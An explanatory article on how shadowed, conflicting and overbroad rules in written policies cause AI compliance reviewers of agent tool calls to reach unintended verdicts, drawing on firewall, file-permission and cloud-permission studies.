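# How errors in human-written policies limit AI reviewers that check compliance

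## Intended policy, written policy and the reviewer's verdict

An AI compliance reviewer permits or denies each action another AI system proposes by comparing it with a written policy. The people who write the policy may make mistakes, such as writing two rules that contradict each other or a rule that permits more than they meant. If the reviewer treats the policy as correct, those mistakes carry over into its verdicts even when it never misreads a rule. Computer security researchers have long studied the same problem in firewalls and file permissions, where ordinary software applies the rules exactly.

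### A refund desk with four rules

Suppose an online shop puts an AI agent in charge of refunds. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by using other software. The model only produces text. As AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explains in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, surrounding software turns that text into tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs. One such call might be a request to refund $80 on order 5512. The agent can't affect the outside world until a tool call goes through, so the shop has a reviewer check each call against four rules first.

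1. Permit any refund to a gold customer.
2. Deny any refund on an order older than 90 days.
3. Deny any refund to a gold customer under fraud review.
4. Permit any account change requested by staff.

The reviewer reads the rules from the top and applies the first one that matches the proposed action. If no rule matches, the reviewer denies the action.

A gold customer whose account is under fraud review asks for a $400 refund on an order from three weeks ago, and the agent proposes it. The reviewer checks rule 1 first. The customer is gold and the action is a refund, so the reviewer approves it without reaching rule 3. Rule 3 can never take effect, because it covers only gold customers and rule 1 already approves all their refunds. The reviewer applied the four rules correctly, yet it approved a refund that the shop wrote rule 3 to stop.

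Rule 4 is worded too broadly. Its author was thinking of changes of address but wrote "any account change", so the reviewer also lets the agent replace the bank account that receives a customer's refunds when someone on the staff asks.

The intended policy is the set of decisions the shop would want in every case, whether or not anyone has written them down. The written policy is the set of rules the reviewer receives, in prose or in code. The verdict is what the reviewer decides. A literal reviewer never departs from the written policy on purpose. If it makes no mistakes, it produces the following results at the refund desk.

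| Proposed action | Deciding rule | Verdict | Intended policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to a gold customer in good standing, order 20 days old | 1 | permit | permit |
| Refund to a gold customer under fraud review, order 20 days old | 1 | permit | deny |
| Refund to an ordinary customer, order 120 days old | 2 | deny | deny |
| New delivery address, requested by staff | 4 | permit | permit |
| New bank account for refunds, requested by staff | 4 | permit | deny |

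An outsider with only the four rules could not fill in the last column and would have to ask someone at the shop. A gold customer with a 120-day-old order gets a refund under rule 1. Perhaps the shop exempts gold customers from the time limit, or the author of rule 2 forgot about them. An ordinary customer with a ten-day-old order gets no refund because no rule permits one. Human clerks may handle those requests, or the omission may be an oversight.

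In real organisations, the person who knows what a policy should say often cannot see the rules that the system enforces. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009), in *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, interviewed 13 people who managed door locks or file permissions at five organisations. They distinguished policy makers, who decide the intended policy, from policy implementers, who turn it into the "implemented policy" that the system enforces. Makers typically could not view the implemented policy directly, and implementers did not always know what the makers intended. Two of the administrators asked for the access lists to their doors once or twice a year and occasionally found people on them who should not have had access. One of them attributed this to a "slip of the finger". The sample is too small to show how common such errors are, and it includes nobody from a for-profit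 company, but the interviews show how an organisation can enforce rules for months without anyone who knows the intended policy checking them.

### First match and default deny

Each of the four rules is an access-control rule. As described in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, such a rule has an effect (permit or deny), a scope (who does what to which resource) and often a condition, such as a limit on the amount. A reviewer that applies such rules to an agent is one kind of guardrail, a mechanism that filters what a language model produces or does. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) also uses the term for lists of banned phrases, classifiers that recognise harmful content, a second model that judges the first one's output, and monitors that inspect each action and can stop the run.

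A set of rules also needs a method for combining them. The refund desk uses the same method as network firewalls, which filter traffic between computer networks. According to the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, a firewall checks its rules from the top down, takes the action attached to the rule that matches, and denies traffic that matches none. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (2009), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends denying unmatched traffic, which it calls "deny by default". A list of forbidden traffic would need constant updating as networks and programs change. At the refund desk, default deny means that a case the policy's author forgot results in an annoyed customer rather than a wrongful payment. It doesn't prevent the fraud refund or the changed bank account, because in both cases a rule permits the action before the default applies.

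Other systems combine rules differently, so the same four sentences make a different policy. In Cedar, the rule language AWS uses for agents, order has no effect. A matching deny rule overrides any matching permit rule, and an action that no rule permits is denied. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, applies the first matching rule but checks all deny rules first, then the rules that ask a human, then the allow rules. Under either method, rule 3 would work and the shop would keep its $400, but rule 2 would also start refusing gold customers with old orders. If the shop meant to exempt them, the new method would replace one error with another. The bank-account change goes through under all of these methods because no deny rule covers it.

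Rule 2 currently changes no decisions at the desk, because it stops only refunds to ordinary customers, which the default would stop anyway. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives a reason to write such deny rules anyway: someone may later add a broader permit, and the deny rule will override it. This works in Cedar, but in a first-match list it works only if the new permit is placed below rule 2.

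### Policy errors, translation errors and checking errors

A policy error is a case where the written policy and the intended policy lead to different decisions. The fraud refund and the changed bank account are both examples. Policy errors can also appear when an organisation changes and nobody updates its rules. Bauer and colleagues recount the $7.2 billion trading loss that the bank Société Générale reported in 2008. An employee had moved from a compliance job, monitoring trades, to a job making them, and kept access rights from the old post that the bank should have removed.

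A translation error is a change of meaning introduced when a person or program turns a prose policy into rules a machine can check. A clear example appears in AWS's documentation, where the prose requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less" but the formal rule printed beneath it permits only amounts below $500. The rule would therefore refuse a customer owed exactly $500, even though the prose allows the refund. The companion page about natural language words the requirement as "less than $500", which matches the rule, so a reader of both pages cannot tell which limit the author wanted.

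That slip does little harm, but a wrong connective can do more. AWS gives the example of a refund rule meant for customers who are gold or platinum but written with "and" instead of "or". No customer holds both tiers at once, so the rule permits no refunds. This kind of mistake is easy to make in prose. AWS also warns against conditions of the form "A or B and C", which a translator can read as either "(A or B) and C" or "A or (B and C)".

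A checking error occurs when the reviewer's verdict differs from what the written policy prescribes. For example, an ordinary customer sends the refund desk a moving letter about a 120-day-old order, and the reviewer approves the refund even though rule 2 denies it. Language models also make checking errors after reading the rule correctly. *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes "under-enforcement", in which a guardrail model's written reasoning identifies a violation but its final decision is "safe", and "over-enforcement", in which the reasoning supports a harmless reading but the decision is "unsafe". A refund reviewer would under-enforce if it noted the order's age, cited rule 2 and then returned "permit".

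The same mistake can count as a policy error, a translation error or a checking error, depending on where it happens. If the shop gives the reviewer formal rules that contain the $500 mistake, the mistake is already part of the written policy, and even a perfect reviewer will enforce it. The translation error has then become a policy error, provided the original prose was what the shop wanted. If the reviewer instead works from the prose and takes "$500 or less" to exclude $500, it has made a checking error.

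A reviewer's error can also cancel an error in the written policy. A careless reviewer that skips rule 1, applies rule 3 and refuses the customer under fraud review has misapplied the written policy but done what the shop wanted. So a test of how well a reviewer follows its rules does not measure how often it reaches the decision the organisation wants, and a reviewer can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

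### A formal definition

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, give a compact version of the difference between intended and written policy, which they adapt from research on access control. They treat a policy as a function:

ψ : Σ × A → {permit, deny}

Here Σ is the set of possible states, and a state σ contains everything relevant to the decision, including database records, the conversation so far and system settings. A is the set of possible actions, where an action is a tool call with its arguments filled in. For the fraud refund, σ records that the customer has gold status, that a fraud review is open and that the order is three weeks old, and a is a $400 refund on that order. The function returns one of two answers for each pair (σ, a).

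Choi and colleagues then take two such functions. The specified policy, π_spec, is the one that the written documents induce, and the required policy, π_req, is the one that reflects what the organisation actually needs. These correspond to the written and the intended policy. The policy gap is the set of pairs on which they disagree:

Gap(π_spec, π_req) = {(σ, a) ∈ Σ × A : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)}

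Each member of the set is one policy error. The $400 refund is a policy error while the fraud review is open, but not if the shop clears the customer, even though the action and the rules stay the same. The term covers more than gaps in the everyday sense, which are cases the rules don't address. Both faulty decisions at the refund desk come from rules that clearly address the case.

Choi and colleagues use the same definition to derive two ways an agent can fail: an execution failure, in which it breaks the written rules, and what they call an alignment failure, in which it follows those rules but violates the required policy. The corresponding failures for a reviewer are checking errors and policy errors. Choi and colleagues also use the distinction to build tests that any agent following the written rules must fail.

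The definition simplifies in two ways. It assumes that the intended policy gives exactly one answer for each pair, but Bauer and colleagues point out that several people can have conflicting intentions for the same resource. It also assumes that a prose document settles every case. If the document doesn't cover a case or has two defensible readings, somebody must choose an answer before there is a function to compare.

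The number of pairs in a policy gap does not measure the damage, because a gap may contain millions of pairs that never arise, or a single pair that arises forty times a day. An organisation would want to know the policy error rate, which is the share of the actions under review that fall inside the gap. This rate is also used in the formula for a reviewer's reliability.

### What perfect checking would leave

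Perfect checking is possible for rules as simple as the refund desk's. Amer and colleagues proved that a monitor which sees every action and can stop it can block all forbidden sequences of actions and allow all permitted ones if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences are forbidden. The four rules meet that condition because they depend on a customer's tier, an order's age, a fraud flag, the type of action and who requested it. Amer and colleagues add that exact enforcement does not establish that the policy was the right one.

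In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a checker that compares every tool call with rules written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. They proved that the checker's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules for every possible history of events. On a customer-service benchmark covering retail, airline and telecom work, agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal rules forbid when they ran without the checker, and none when they ran with it.

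However, the proof starts from formal rules, while the benchmark supplies its policies in prose. An AI tool drafted the formal version and the researchers corrected it by hand. They write that errors or omissions in that step "are not caught by the proofs". Two of the 45 rules came out stricter than the prose, and they account for 164 of the 1,702 calls the system stopped, or about one in ten. Sankar and colleagues knew of the difference and counted those calls separately, but a team that had missed it would have seen the same refusals with the same proofs. The guarantee also fails if the checker receives false facts, such as a database entry that wrongly lists a customer as gold.

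*ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents a guardrail that runs its policy as executable rules, cautions that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Choi and colleagues go further and argue that all enforcement frameworks for agents assume the specification is complete and correct, and faithfully enforce any flaws in it.

If every reviewer checked this exactly, checking errors would disappear, but the shop would still pay the customer under fraud review. The remaining error would depend on how often people write faulty rules like the refund desk's and how often those rules affect real requests. By comparing rule 1 with rule 3, the reviewer could work out that rule 3 can never apply and report it. But it couldn't tell from the wording of rule 4 that its author had only addresses in mind.

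## Conflicting and shadowed rules

Rule 3 at the refund desk fails because of its place in the list. If the shop moved it above rule 1, the reviewer would refuse refunds to gold customers under fraud review, as the shop intended. Firewall administrators run into the same problem with similar lists, which are sometimes thousands of rules long. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) defines five "anomalies", or ways that rules in a list can interfere with each other or do nothing. Some anomalies are mistakes, while others are ordinary ways of writing a policy.

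### Five kinds of anomaly

The definitions use the cases each rule matches, its decision and its position in the order, so they apply to refunds as well as network traffic. In the table, rule A is above rule B, and M(A) and M(B) are the sets of cases they match. The examples treat the refund desk's default as a written fifth rule, "Deny everything".

| Anomaly | Cases matched | Decisions | Refund desk |
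|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | M(B) lies inside M(A) or equals it | opposite | Rule 1 shadows rule 3 |
| Generalisation | M(A) lies inside M(B) | opposite | Rule 5 generalises rules 1 and 4 |
| Correlation | M(A) and M(B) overlap, but neither contains the other | opposite | Rules 1 and 2 |
| Redundancy | One set contains the other | same | Rule 5 makes rule 2 redundant |
| Irrelevance | The rule matches no case that can reach the reviewer | either | No example |

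Al-Shaer and colleagues call shadowing a critical error. A shadowed rule never takes effect, so the firewall permits traffic the rule was meant to block or blocks traffic it was meant to permit. *Semantics-Preserving Simplification of Real-World Firewall Rule Sets* (2016) describes a small firewall script from the internet in which later rules could never apply. The researchers installed the script on their own systems and confirmed the fault.

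People use generalisation to write exceptions. If the shop moved rule 3 above rule 1, the list would first refuse refunds to gold customers under fraud review and then permit them for all other gold customers. Rule 1 would become a generalisation of rule 3, and the policy would do what the shop wanted. Al-Shaer and colleagues therefore treat generalisation only as a warning for the administrator to check.

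Correlation is also a warning. The sequence of rules 1 and 2 determines what happens to a gold customer with an old order, and the policy's author may never have thought about that case.

Redundant and irrelevant rules change no decisions. Rule 2, for example, is redundant because it repeats the default. A rule about purchases made in a branch would be irrelevant if the shop sold only online. Al-Shaer and colleagues count redundancy as an error because the firewall takes time to check unneeded rules, although they accept that administrators sometimes prefer to have them.

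Comparing rules two at a time misses some anomalies. *Detecting and Resolving Firewall Policy Anomalies* (Hu, Ahn and Kulkarni, 2012) extended shadowing to include a later rule that several earlier rules jointly block. Suppose a shop permits refunds under $100 in one rule and refunds of $100 or more in the next, and then denies refunds to customers under fraud review. Neither permit alone covers every case in the denial, but together they do, so the denial never applies.

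Hu and colleagues also define a rule as redundant if deleting it changes no decision. By that test, rule 3 at the refund desk is redundant as well as shadowed. An administrator who deleted every redundant rule would remove the only record that the shop wanted to stop those refunds.

Researchers still use these terms, but not always in the same sense. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) deals with policies whose conditions are judgements made by machine-learning models. It describes generalisation as a less specific rule masking a more specific one, which would be shadowing under the 2005 definitions.

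### An experiment with 12 administrators

Al-Shaer and colleagues built a program that finds these anomalies and ran it on rules from their university and from local companies. It often found anomalies that people had missed when reading the rules. They then tested how often administrators introduce anomalies.

Twelve network administrators with varying experience each wrote firewall rules to meet given security requirements, first for a single firewall and then for a network with three. Their answers averaged 40 rules for the single firewall and 90 for the three together. The researchers ran their program on each answer and divided the number of anomalies it found by the number of rules.

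| Expertise | One firewall | Three firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8% (about 3 of 40 rules) | 18% (about 16 of 90) |
| Intermediate | 13% (about 5) | 26% (about 23) |
| Beginner | 27% (about 11) | 39% (about 35) |

A network with several firewalls can have more anomalies, because traffic may pass through two or three rule lists. The first firewall may block traffic that the next one would permit, or let through traffic that the next one blocks. Al-Shaer and colleagues call traffic that is let through and then blocked "spurious traffic". A shop would have a similar arrangement if its reviewer approved an agent's refund and the payment system then applied its own limits.

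Redundant and spurious rules were common at every level of expertise. Deleting a redundant rule would change nothing. Spurious traffic still gets stopped, although it first crosses part of the network and makes denial-of-service attacks easier. Much of the anomaly count therefore comes from rules that don't affect whether traffic reaches its destination.

Al-Shaer and colleagues describe their percentages as a "margin of error", but their program only compared the rules with one another. It did not check them against the requirements, so the experiment doesn't show how many answers would have let in the wrong traffic. Some of the anomalies may have been deliberate exceptions. The count also leaves out requirements that an administrator forgot and mistakes that involve only one rule. For example, Rule 4 at the refund desk lets the agent replace a customer's bank account, but it doesn't overlap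 with any of the three rules above it.

Even a real error affects only the cases it covers. Suppose the refund desk handles 1,000 requests a day, two of them from gold customers under fraud review with recent orders. One rule in four is shadowed, but this causes only two wrong decisions a day, or 0.2%. If fraudsters learned that gold accounts always get their refunds, that share could rise to 5% without any change to the rules.

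Twelve people across three levels is a small sample, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. In a later experiment, Valenza, Basile and colleagues (2017), *Classification and Analysis of Communication Protection Policy Anomalies*, tested 30 administrators, ten at each of three levels. The administrators had unlimited time to set up protected connections in a small network to meet five requirements, such as "all the administrators must securely reach the accounting service". Twenty-eight of the 30 introduced at least one anomaly, including nine of the ten experts. Anomalies made up 64% of the rules for the least experienced group, 49% for the middle group and 32% for the experts.

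Those figures are not comparable with the ones from 2005, because Valenza and colleagues left out shadowing and redundancy and counted mostly new types specific to protected connections. In their study, three of the ten least experienced administrators wrote contradictions, for example by encrypting traffic that the company needed to inspect. One administrator in the middle group and none of the experts did so. However, five experts added superfluous layers of encryption, compared with three people in each of the other groups. Valenza and colleagues think the experts probably did this on purpose, as an extra defence.

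Policies in working systems can contain anomalies even when experts maintain them. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work by Al-Shaer and Hamed that found anomalies in firewall policies maintained by several administrators, including nine experts.

### Conflict-resolution methods

Whether a conflict leads to a wrong decision depends on how the system chooses between the conflicting rules. *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) describes several methods for doing this. Four of them would have the following results for gold customers at the refund desk.

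| Method | Under fraud review, recent order (rules 1 and 3) | In good standing, old order (rules 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Order: the first matching rule wins | permit | permit |
| Deny first: any denial wins | deny | deny |
| Most specific first: the narrower rule wins | deny | undecided |
| Most recent first: the newest rule wins | deny | deny |

The last row assumes that the shop wrote its rules in numbered order. Choosing the most specific rule works for the fraud refund because customers under fraud review are a subset of gold customers. It doesn't work for rules 1 and 2 because neither covers a subset of the other's cases. A system that uses this method therefore needs a second one for such conflicts.

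*CloudFix* (2025) describes access policies in Amazon's cloud, where a denial overrides any conflicting permit, as in Cedar. A permit can't shadow a denial, so if a rule denies something to a whole group, the policy's author can't make an exception for one member by adding a permit for that person.

At the time of the study by Reeder and colleagues, Windows combined two methods of resolving conflicts between rules. If two conflicting rules covered the same file but named different people or groups, the denial won. If one rule covered a folder and the other a file inside it, the file rule won, even if it named a large group and the folder rule named one person. A policy author who had learned that denials win would sometimes be wrong about who had access.

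### Giving Jana access to a file

Reeder and colleagues tested whether people could get the permissions they wanted under different methods. They recruited 54 students in technical subjects who used computers daily but had never been system administrators. Each student played a teaching assistant who looked after the file server of a music department, with roughly 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. Eighteen students worked with each of three set-ups:

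- the standard Windows XP permissions window, with the Windows method;
- an experimental interface called the Expandable Grid, also with the Windows method;
- the Expandable Grid with a new method, which chose the most specific rule and fell back on deny first if neither rule was more specific.

The Windows XP window listed the rules, and a user had to click three times to see the resulting permissions. The grid showed those permissions directly, with a green square if a person could use a file and a red one if not. During about ten minutes of training, the experimenter warned participants that the resulting permissions could differ from individual rules because of how rules combine, but did not explain how the methods worked.

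In one task, a teaching assistant named Jana complained that she couldn't edit a handout, and participants had to let her read and change it. Jana belonged to two groups, one that was allowed to use the file and one that was denied access, so Windows refused her. Many participants added a rule allowing Jana to use the file. Windows XP then displayed that rule, and many assumed they had finished, but the group's denial overrode it and Jana still couldn't open the handout.

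To solve the problem under the Windows method, participants had to either delete the group's denial, which could also give other members access, or remove Jana from the group, which could change her access to other files. Under the new method, a rule for Jana was enough because it overrode the less specific rule for her group.

With the standard Windows set-up, 8 of the 18 participants completed the task correctly. With the grid and the new method, 16 of 18 did. With the grid and the Windows method, only 2 of 18 succeeded, although the grid showed them that Jana was still locked out. Clicking her red square could add a rule allowing her in, but the square stayed red.

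Reeder and colleagues set five other tasks involving conflicts. They counted an answer as correct only if it produced the requested permissions without unnecessary side effects.

| Task | Grid, new method | Grid, Windows method | Windows XP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jana: give access despite a group denial | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo: the same problem with other files | 72% | 22% | 39% |
| Charles: keep his access when he joins a barred group | 56% | 6% | 0% |
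| Kent: the reverse of Charles's task | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Lance: deny access to everything in a folder | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Adria: the reverse of Lance's task | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| All six tasks | 70% | 42% | 33% |

Lance's task carried the greater security risk. One rule denied him access to a folder, but another let a group he belonged to read the grade book inside it. The Windows method gave precedence to the rule for the file, so he could read the grades unless the participant noticed this and made another change. None of the 18 people using Windows XP completed this task correctly.

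The new method did worse on Kent's task, where a group's denial was supposed to override permissions he already held. His personal permissions were more specific, so they stayed in effect, and half the participants failed. The tasks came in balanced pairs, so the new method's overall lead isn't simply due to tasks that suited it. But Reeder and colleagues had no data on how often administrators face each kind of task, and couldn't conclude that the new method is always better. The participants were also novices, and experienced administrators would probably know more of the Windows method's quirks.

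The study shows that an author can read a rule correctly and still be wrong about what the policy does. "Allow Jana" is clear, but under Windows' deny-first method it has no effect while her group is denied access. A reviewer that correctly applied this method to the participants' finished permissions could still refuse Jana.

### Counts from real rule lists

Several studies have counted conflicts in rules that organisations use. Bhatt, Okita and Rao (2008), in *Fast, Cheap, and In Control*, examined more than 50 configurations from 34 firewalls and found that longer rule lists had more overlapping rules with opposite decisions. They didn't count deliberate exceptions separately, although their other work suggested that exceptions did not account for most of the overlaps.

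Bhatt and colleagues also describe how such problems arise. In one case, support staff copied about 350 rules by hand from an old firewall to its replacement. The old firewall had six deny rules, but the copy had 12. Other rules were missing, were out of order or had the wrong decision. In another migration, administrators cleaned up the rules before moving them, but the number of partly ineffective rules rose again in the following months as the list grew.

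Hu and colleagues analysed firewall policies, most from university networks and some from large internet providers. On average, 6.5% of the rules were redundant, but comparing rules two at a time would have identified only 3.8% of the rules as redundant. The researchers also assigned each conflict a preferred decision, based largely on how vulnerable the affected machines were. The existing order of the rules gave the preferred decision in 63% of conflicts. The other 37% cannot all be counted as policy errors, because the preferred decisions came from the researchers' risk scores and the administrators may have wanted something else.

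*LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent counts of overlapping rules. In a large cloud provider's network, 69 of 237 access lists had overlapping rules, and 48 of those lists had more than 20 overlaps each. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 access lists contained rules that overlapped and gave opposite decisions.

The campus figure includes ordinary exceptions, such as a permit for two particular machines followed by a rule that denies everything. When Mondal and colleagues excluded pairs in which one rule's cases lie wholly inside the other's, the figure fell to about 18.6%. But a shadowed rule's cases can also lie wholly inside another rule's, so this removes many shadowed rules along with the exceptions. Most of the remaining conflicts are correlations. Neither percentage shows how many lists contain a shadowed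 rule. They also can't be compared with the percentages in the 2005 experiment, because they count lists with at least one conflict and the experiment counted rules.

Mondal and colleagues studied what happens when a language model writes a new rule for an existing list. In a small test, GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly, but where each rule belonged in the list depended on what the user wanted in cases that other rules also covered. Users had to answer 17 questions about such cases to configure three routers. A more capable model would still need some way to learn those answers, because the existing rules don't contain them.

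The largest recent figures come from FireMon, a company that sells software for managing firewall rules. Its *58% of Firewalls Fail High Severity Compliance Checks* (2026) reports that 17% of rules were redundant or shadowed and 69% were unused, based on 9.2 million policy checks. An August 2026 opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine misread the first figure as one rule in six "overruling another". A redundant rule gives the same decision as the rule that covers it, and FireMon doesn't say how many of the 17% were shadowed.

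A year earlier, FireMon reported that more than 10% of rules were redundant or shadowed and 30% were unused, but that sample covered only new customers, so the difference is weak evidence that rules are getting worse. Companies that buy such software may also have messier rules than most. Wool's *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009) acknowledges the same limitation in its 84 rule sets, which came from organisations seeking an audit.

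All of these counts come from network rules, many of which accumulated over years. A policy for an AI agent may be much shorter. Sankar and colleagues formalised 45 customer-service rules, close to the number in the 2005 single-firewall exercise. A shorter list leaves fewer chances for conflict, but it may be harder to check. Network addresses and port numbers come from finite sets, so a program can work out exactly where two firewall rules overlap. It can't do that for a condition such as "the customer has a good reason" until someone defines what counts as a good reason.

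Some systems avoid conflicts by leaving out deny rules. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines, standard network policies can only permit traffic, so they can't contradict each other. The policies can still be missing or too loose. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin Navarro and colleagues, 2025) reports 634 network misconfigurations in 287 open-source applications from six organisations. One of the most common was having no network policy, which leaves Kubernetes at its default of permitting all traffic between applications. If the refund desk gave up deny rules, it would have to rewrite rule 1 as "Permit any refund to a gold customer who is not under fraud review", and anyone who later added another permit rule would have to remember to include the same exception.

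## Rules that allow too much

Rule 4 at the refund desk is too broad but doesn't conflict with any other rule, so a program like the one in the experiment with 12 firewall administrators would miss the mistake. Researchers can only tell whether a rule is too broad by comparing it with something outside the list of rules. Studies use different comparisons, so their figures measure different things.

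### Guidelines, needs and intentions

A rule may permit more than general security guidelines allow, more than the task needs, or more than its author meant. Only the last is a policy error in the strict sense, because the written policy then differs from the intended one.

A rule can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a trade guideline tells shops to list each permitted type of account change and to let staff log in only from known network addresses. Four of one shop's permissions might compare as follows.

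| Permission | More than the guideline allows? | More than the task needs? | More than the author meant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any account change requested by staff (rule 4) | yes | yes | yes |
| Staff log-ins from any address, because staff travel | yes | no | no |
| Refunds up to $5,000, although no order has exceeded $800 | no | yes | no |
| Any refund to a gold customer (rule 1) | no | no | yes |

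The shop's owner chose the $5,000 limit because she plans to start selling furniture, so the rule matches her intention even though it lets the agent do more than it currently needs to. Rule 1 permits a type of action that the agent does need, since its job includes refunding gold customers. But the rule still causes policy errors, because it allows refunds to customers under fraud review.

Researchers seldom know what a rule's author meant. In *Overprivilege Analysis of Security Policies in Serverless Cloud Applications*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) describe a case where the intention is on record. In December 2021, AWS accidentally let its support service read stored files by adding a permission to the ready-made policy it offers for that service. AWS had meant to let the service see only information about the files (metadata).

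Most studies instead compare rules with guidelines or with what was needed. Their findings count as policy errors only if the organisation wanted to follow the guideline or to grant nothing beyond what was needed. Many organisations say they aim for least privilege, the security principle that each person or program should have only the rights its job requires. But an organisation may deliberately allow more than is needed, as the shop does with its refund limit.

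### Firewalls that break common guidelines

In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2004) examined 37 rule sets that organisations were using on Check Point firewalls in 2000 and 2001. He looked for 12 types of error, such as letting any kind of traffic into the network or letting people manage the firewall over an insecure connection. Almost 80% of the firewalls had both of these errors, and nine of the 12 types appeared in more than half of the rule sets. All but one of the firewalls had more than one error, and the remaining firewall had one.

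Wool didn't know what the organisations wanted their firewalls to do. His data didn't even show which machines were web servers and which were desktop computers. He therefore took the position of an external auditor and counted breaches of well-established guidelines. He acknowledges that a policy one company finds acceptable could be completely unacceptable to another.

This method can count harmless rules as errors. One of the two most common errors was a rule that allowed outgoing traffic to any destination, and Wool concedes that such a rule can be safe if other rules block the unwanted traffic. The method also misses rules that follow every guideline but permit something the company didn't want, so Wool thinks the real protection may be worse than his results suggest.

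Older versions of the Check Point software switched on three of the broad permissions by default, so an administrator who accepted the standard settings got them without writing a rule. Version 4.1 switched them off and added a set-up wizard that could prevent two more errors. Together these changes could have prevented five errors, but the average number fell only from 9.63 on older versions to 7.17 on newer ones. Wool's likely explanation is that companies that upgraded an existing firewall kept their old settings.

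Wool (2010) repeated the exercise in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, more than twice as many as before. He checked 54 rule sets from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco firewalls for 36 types of error that could occur on either make. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that let some machines send any type of traffic to any destination. Wool calls these rules "gross mistakes by any account". He also found that 42% of the firewalls let in Microsoft file-sharing traffic, which many internet worms had used to spread.

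For some types of traffic, Wool had to guess from a rule's breadth whether it was a mistake. A company has to let outsiders reach its web servers, so a rule that admits web traffic isn't necessarily an error. But few networks have hundreds of web servers, so he counted an error if web traffic could reach more than 256 addresses, on the grounds that a badly written rule was almost always the cause.

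Wool also found that more complex firewalls had more errors. For a Check Point firewall, he defined firewall complexity as

FC = (rules × interfaces) + objects

Interfaces are the firewall's network connections, and objects are the named machines and groups of addresses that its rules refer to. For a Cisco firewall, FC is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50, to allow for standard lines that have little to do with filtering. The number of errors was roughly

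errors ≈ 8 · log₁₀(FC) − 10

A Check Point firewall with 100 rules, four interfaces and 600 objects has an FC of 100 × 4 + 600 = 1,000. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, so the formula predicts 8 × 3 − 10 = 14 of the 36 types of error. For an FC of 10,000, it predicts 8 × 4 − 10 = 22, so a tenfold increase in complexity adds eight types of error. Individual firewalls varied widely around these figures. At an FC of 1,000, Wool's lines one standard deviation below and above his fit are at about 8 and 21 errors.

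Wool concludes that complex rule sets are too hard for administrators to manage, and recommends installing a separate small firewall for a new part of a network. But his count doesn't show that administrators make more mistakes per rule on complex firewalls, because he counted each type of error once per firewall, however many rules shared it. A longer list of rules is more likely to contain each type of error at least once, even if the share of bad rules stays the same. The formula also can't predict the number of errors in a company's refund policy, which has no interfaces or network objects.

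The two samples may overstate the problem. The rule sets came from organisations that were willing to pay for an audit, and Wool accepts that this could have skewed the samples towards complex and badly configured firewalls. He also had a commercial interest as co-founder and chief technical officer of AlgoSec, which sells the auditing software that the organisations in the later survey used. He argues, however, that the results match the experience of many colleagues and that worms spread widely in those years through traffic that a well-configured firewall could easily have blocked. The rule sets are now more than 20 years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current firewalls.

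### Cloud permissions that the code never uses

Yeboah-Duako and Datta compared the permissions that serverless applications had with the permissions they needed. These applications consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. A function needs permission for each type of action it takes on other cloud services, such as reading a file or deleting a database record. The researchers analysed 789 open-source applications from the code-sharing site GitHub, which ran on AWS and contained 1,293 functions in total.

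One of these applications is a template with five functions, which create, list, read, update and delete database records. Each function needs one permission. The developer wrote a single policy that gave all five functions the same six permissions, including one that no function uses. The application therefore has 30 permissions but needs only five. An attacker who took over the function that lists records could use its extra permissions to delete them.

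To measure needs on a large scale, the researchers built a program called PrivLess, which examines an application's code without running it. It works in five steps:

1. Find where each function starts and follow the other code it uses.
2. List the calls that this code makes to AWS services.
3. Look up the permission each call requires, using a table compiled from AWS's software and documentation.
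4. Remove any permission on the resulting list that the developer never granted, on the assumption that the application already works.
5. Add back some permissions that the developer granted and the analysis may have missed, such as those for writing logs.

PrivLess treats any other permission in the developer's policy as excess. Some programming frameworks hide calls from this kind of analysis, so PrivLess may miss a call and wrongly report a permission the application needs as excess.

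It also can't tell why a developer granted a permission. In a restaurant-ordering application, all 11 functions could use every action of a tool that installs new versions of software, although none ever did. Those permissions exceed what the functions need, but the developer may have granted them on purpose, apparently to support automatic updates.

PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 of the 789 applications (47.7%). The paper's introduction gives an average of 418.75 permissions granted per application and 1.55 needed, while its results section gives 683.37 and 2.40. The totals, 538,390 permissions granted and 1,896 needed, fit the averages in the results section. Dividing the totals by the number of functions gives about 416 and 1.5, so the introduction's averages may be per function.

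Either average is consistent with the finding that about half the applications had no excess, because a minority of applications held nearly all the permissions. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The very large numbers come from wildcards, symbols that each stand for many permissions. For example, "s3:*" permits every action on S3, AWS's file storage service. Yeboah-Duako and Datta counted 229 such actions in one case study, where a single function needed only one.

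| | Applications | Average permissions granted | Share of all permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without wildcards | 605 | 14.72 | 1.7% |
| With wildcards | 184 | 2,877.62 | 98.3% |

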